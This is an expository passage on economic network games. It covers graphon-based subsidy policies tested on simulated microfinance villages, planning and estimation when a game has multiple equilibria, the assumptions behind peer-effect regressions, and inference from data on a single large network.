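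In the school with communities of 75 and 25 per cent, α = 0.8 and θ = 1, the best policy can be described by two numbers, one for each community. With a budget that would allow an increase of 0.2 for everyone, it adds 0.22 to each return in the large community and 0.10 in the small one. The average payoff rises from 1.68 to 2.45, compared with 2.42 if everyone gets 0.2.

Parise and Ozdaglar tested the method on simulated villages in which people decide how much to invest in a microfinance programme. For each village size (300, 600 and 1,200 people), they drew 80 networks from a graphon with four equally likely communities, two tightly connected and two less so. The standalone return was 0.25 in one of the tightly connected communities and 0.1 in the other three. The budget was 0.02 per person.

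The simulated planner has to estimate the interaction strength and the link rates. It uses a census of everyone's community, current investment and standalone return, along with reports from a tenth of the villagers on how many neighbours they have in each community. It then solves a problem with four unknowns. Two other planners know the whole network. One computes the exact optimum, and the other follows the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue.

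| Gain in welfare over an equal split of the budget | 300 people | 600 people | 1,200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, average | 25.6% | 23.0% | not computed |
| Graphon policy, average | 22.8% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Graphon policy, worst village | 5.6% | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| Eigenvector policy, average | 12.6% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Eigenvector policy, worst village | −12.6% | −12.2% | −12.4% |

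The graphon policy achieved about 98 per cent of the welfare of the exact optimum. The eigenvector policy often did worse than an equal split, probably because the two tightly connected communities have similar eigenvalues. Which of them gets more weight in the eigenvector is then a matter of chance, and only one has the high standalone return.

The test favors the method because the networks come from a four-community graphon and the data contain no noise. The method also reduces the data needed more than the computing. Parise and Ozdaglar left out the exact optimum for 1,200 people, but the formula of Galeotti and colleagues needs only the network's eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which an ordinary computer can find in seconds at that size.

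### Planning when there are several equilibria

Parise and Ozdaglar leave games with several equilibria to future work. In such games a policy's value depends on which equilibrium is played, so the planner has to decide which one to count on. For example, the two linked players with best response min(3, max(0, θ + 2y)) and θ = −1 have three equilibria, in which both play 0, both play 1 or both play 3. A subsidy raises θ for both.

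| Subsidy to each player | Payoff in the best equilibrium | Payoff in the worst equilibrium | Average over all equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1.01 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

A planner who expects the players to reach the best equilibrium sees a constant return of 3 per unit of subsidy, while one who plans for the worst equilibrium sees no return up to a subsidy of 1 and then a jump of 13.5.

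The cautious planner also distributes the money differently. Under the contraction condition, the best policy gives equal subsidies to two identical players with complementary efforts. Here, equal subsidies just above 1 guarantee the good outcome at a cost (the sum of the squared subsidies) of about 2, but subsidies just above 1.2 and 0.6 guarantee it at a cost of about 1.8. The player with the larger subsidy then exerts an effort slightly above 0.2 whatever the other does, which is just enough to make the other start, and both efforts then rise to 3.

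A third option is to assume that players adjust gradually from their current actions, in which case a temporary subsidy can be enough.

With complements, the worst equilibrium is easy to evaluate. When neighbours' effort benefits everyone, as it does here, the worst equilibrium is the smallest one, and repeated best responses from the lowest effort profile reach it. With substitutes this method is not available, and the planner may have to search through many equilibria for each policy.

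### What peer-effect estimates assume

Researchers who study how a teenager's smoking or grades depend on friends usually start from the equation

y_i = X_i b + δ(G_i1 y_1 + … + G_in y_n) + ε_i,

where y_i is the outcome, X_i lists observed characteristics with effects b, and ε_i covers everything unobserved. This is the linear best response with θ_i = X_i b + ε_i. Solving for all outcomes together gives y = (I − δG)⁻¹(Xb + ε), and standard estimators fit this formula to the data. They therefore presume one equilibrium in which nobody is at a limit.

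Bramoullé and colleagues object that the formula often produces negative values for smoking and grades, which cannot be negative, and so misestimates the effects. They add that the outcome it describes is unstable beyond the eigenvalue threshold.

The four-player star with substitutes shows how large the error can be. With θ = 1 and any δ between 1/3 and 1, in the only equilibrium the centre chooses 0 and the three outer players choose 1. A researcher who ignores the floor solves 0 = 1 − 3δ for the centre and concludes that δ is 1/3, which fits the data perfectly even if the true value is 0.7.

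Multiple equilibria add a second source of error. If some pairs in the subsidy example are at 0 and others at 3, a straight line fitted to these data has slope 1 and intercept 0, whereas the players' true response has slope 2 and intercept −1.

Houndetoungan (2021) models outcomes that are counts, such as the number of a student's extracurricular activities, and gives conditions for a unique equilibrium. In that game, both the standard linear model and the Tobit model, which allows for a floor on outcomes, underestimate peer effects even in large samples.

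Parise and Ozdaglar ensure a unique equilibrium in their estimator by searching only among interaction strengths that satisfy the contraction condition. The estimator needs the graphon but not the network. For each candidate strength, they compute the graphon equilibrium and measure its distance from the observed actions, then choose the candidate with the smallest distance. For linear-quadratic games, they prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the population grows, provided that the true value also satisfies the condition. The estimator cannot find a true value that violates the condition, because that value is outside the search range.

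Near the threshold, estimating the interaction strength can be easier than predicting actions. In the constant-graphon example, effort rises from 20 to 32.3 when the link density happens to be 0.51 rather than 0.5. A researcher who observes 32.3 and assumes a density of 0.5 estimates α at 1.94, close to the true 1.9.

Small errors in the estimate of δ matter a great deal to a planner, however. Suppose a researcher estimates δ at 0.020, plus or minus 0.003, in the part of Facebook whose largest eigenvalue is at least 45. If the eigenvalue is 45, the network multiplies the dominant pattern by 10 when δ is 0.020 and by 4.3 when δ is 0.017. When δ is 0.023, the game has no equilibrium without a cap.

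### Estimation with several equilibria

Once the model includes the floor, it may allow several outcomes for the same payoffs. When it does, the payoffs no longer determine how likely each outcome is, so there is no likelihood to maximise. *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games* (2023) calls such models incomplete, and *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2013) reviews the methods for dealing with them.

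Consider pairs of friends who each decide whether to join a club. Each person's cost of joining is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and both friends know both costs but the researcher does not. Joining brings a benefit of δ if the friend joins too. Neither joining is always an equilibrium. Both joining is also an equilibrium if both costs are at most δ, which has probability δ² when δ is below 1. Suppose both friends join in a quarter of all pairs.

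- If friends always reach the equilibrium with more joining, δ² is 1/4 and δ is 0.5.
- If they reach either equilibrium with equal probability, δ²/2 is 1/4 and δ is 0.71.
- Without any assumption about selection, the data imply only that δ is at least 0.5.

Researchers have used all three approaches. Xu and Lee assume that players reach the largest equilibrium, Soetevent and Kooreman give every equilibrium the same probability, and Li and Zhao derive inequalities that hold under any selection. Bramoullé and colleagues suggest giving equal probability to the stable equilibria only. This requires finding all the equilibria for every candidate value of δ, which becomes very slow as the number of players grows.

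*Sharp Test for Equilibrium Uniqueness in Discrete Games with Private Information* gives a test of whether the data come from a single equilibrium. The test requires an observable proxy for the differences between games that the researcher cannot see.

*Inference for Games with Many Players* (Menzel, 2016) avoids choosing a rule for selecting among equilibria when each player responds only to the distribution of actions in the whole population. In a large population, the researcher can learn all they need to know about which equilibrium was reached from the observed share of players choosing each action. Given those shares, players' choices are approximately independent individual decisions. In Menzel's simulations, estimates corrected for small numbers of players perform reasonably well in games with as few as 10 to 15 players.

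Multiple equilibria can even help a researcher estimate the interaction strength. In the investment game where r_i varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, either 0.7 or 99.3 per cent of the population may invest. Suppose a researcher observes one population of each kind, with the same payoffs. These shares correspond to points 2.47 standard deviations below and above the mean of a normal distribution. Dividing the gap of 4.93 by the difference in shares, 0.986, gives 5, which is the true interaction strength, 1, divided by the standard deviation of r_i, 0.2. If both populations had invested at the same rate, the researcher could not have separated the effect of others' choices from the average return.

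### Data from a single large network

On a network, each player faces a different local aggregate, so one population-wide share is not enough. Researchers also often have data on only one network, where all players influence one another to some degree. To learn from it, they need distant players to be nearly independent, so that a large network provides many almost separate pieces of evidence.

*Social Interactions in Large Networks* (Xu 2018) studies games in which players have private information. It shows that, under assumptions that guarantee a unique equilibrium, the dependence between two players' decisions falls with their distance in the network.

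*Inference in Models of Discrete Choice with Social Interactions Using Network Data* (Leung, 2019) allows several equilibria. Players choose between two actions, and an unspecified rule selects the equilibrium they play. To show that dependence dies out, Leung uses the theory of branching processes, which describes whether a chain passing from person to person spreads or ends. Influence can travel only through players who would change their action in response to their neighbours. In a random network with ten links per player, if 8 per cent of players are responsive in this way, each has on average 0.8 responsive neighbours, and the chains end. At 12 per cent the average is 1.2, and the chains can run through the whole network.

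Weak influence between players does not by itself make the actions of distant groups independent. If everyone uses the same public signal to pick an equilibrium, those actions will be correlated even though no chain of influence connects the groups.

Leung also covers models in which players respond to their neighbours' actions in the previous period. Past actions then determine current ones, so equilibrium selection matters only for the starting point, but the researcher needs observations from several periods.

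Ignoring the remaining dependence makes estimates look more precise than they are. In Leung's simulations, standard errors that treat players as independent are often far too small, while those that account for correlation among nearby players work well. Leung also reanalyses data on pineapple farmers in Ghana who learn from one another's harvests. The data cover only three villages, too few to treat each village as one independent observation. Measuring nearness by geography or by the number of links between farmers gives similar standard errors.
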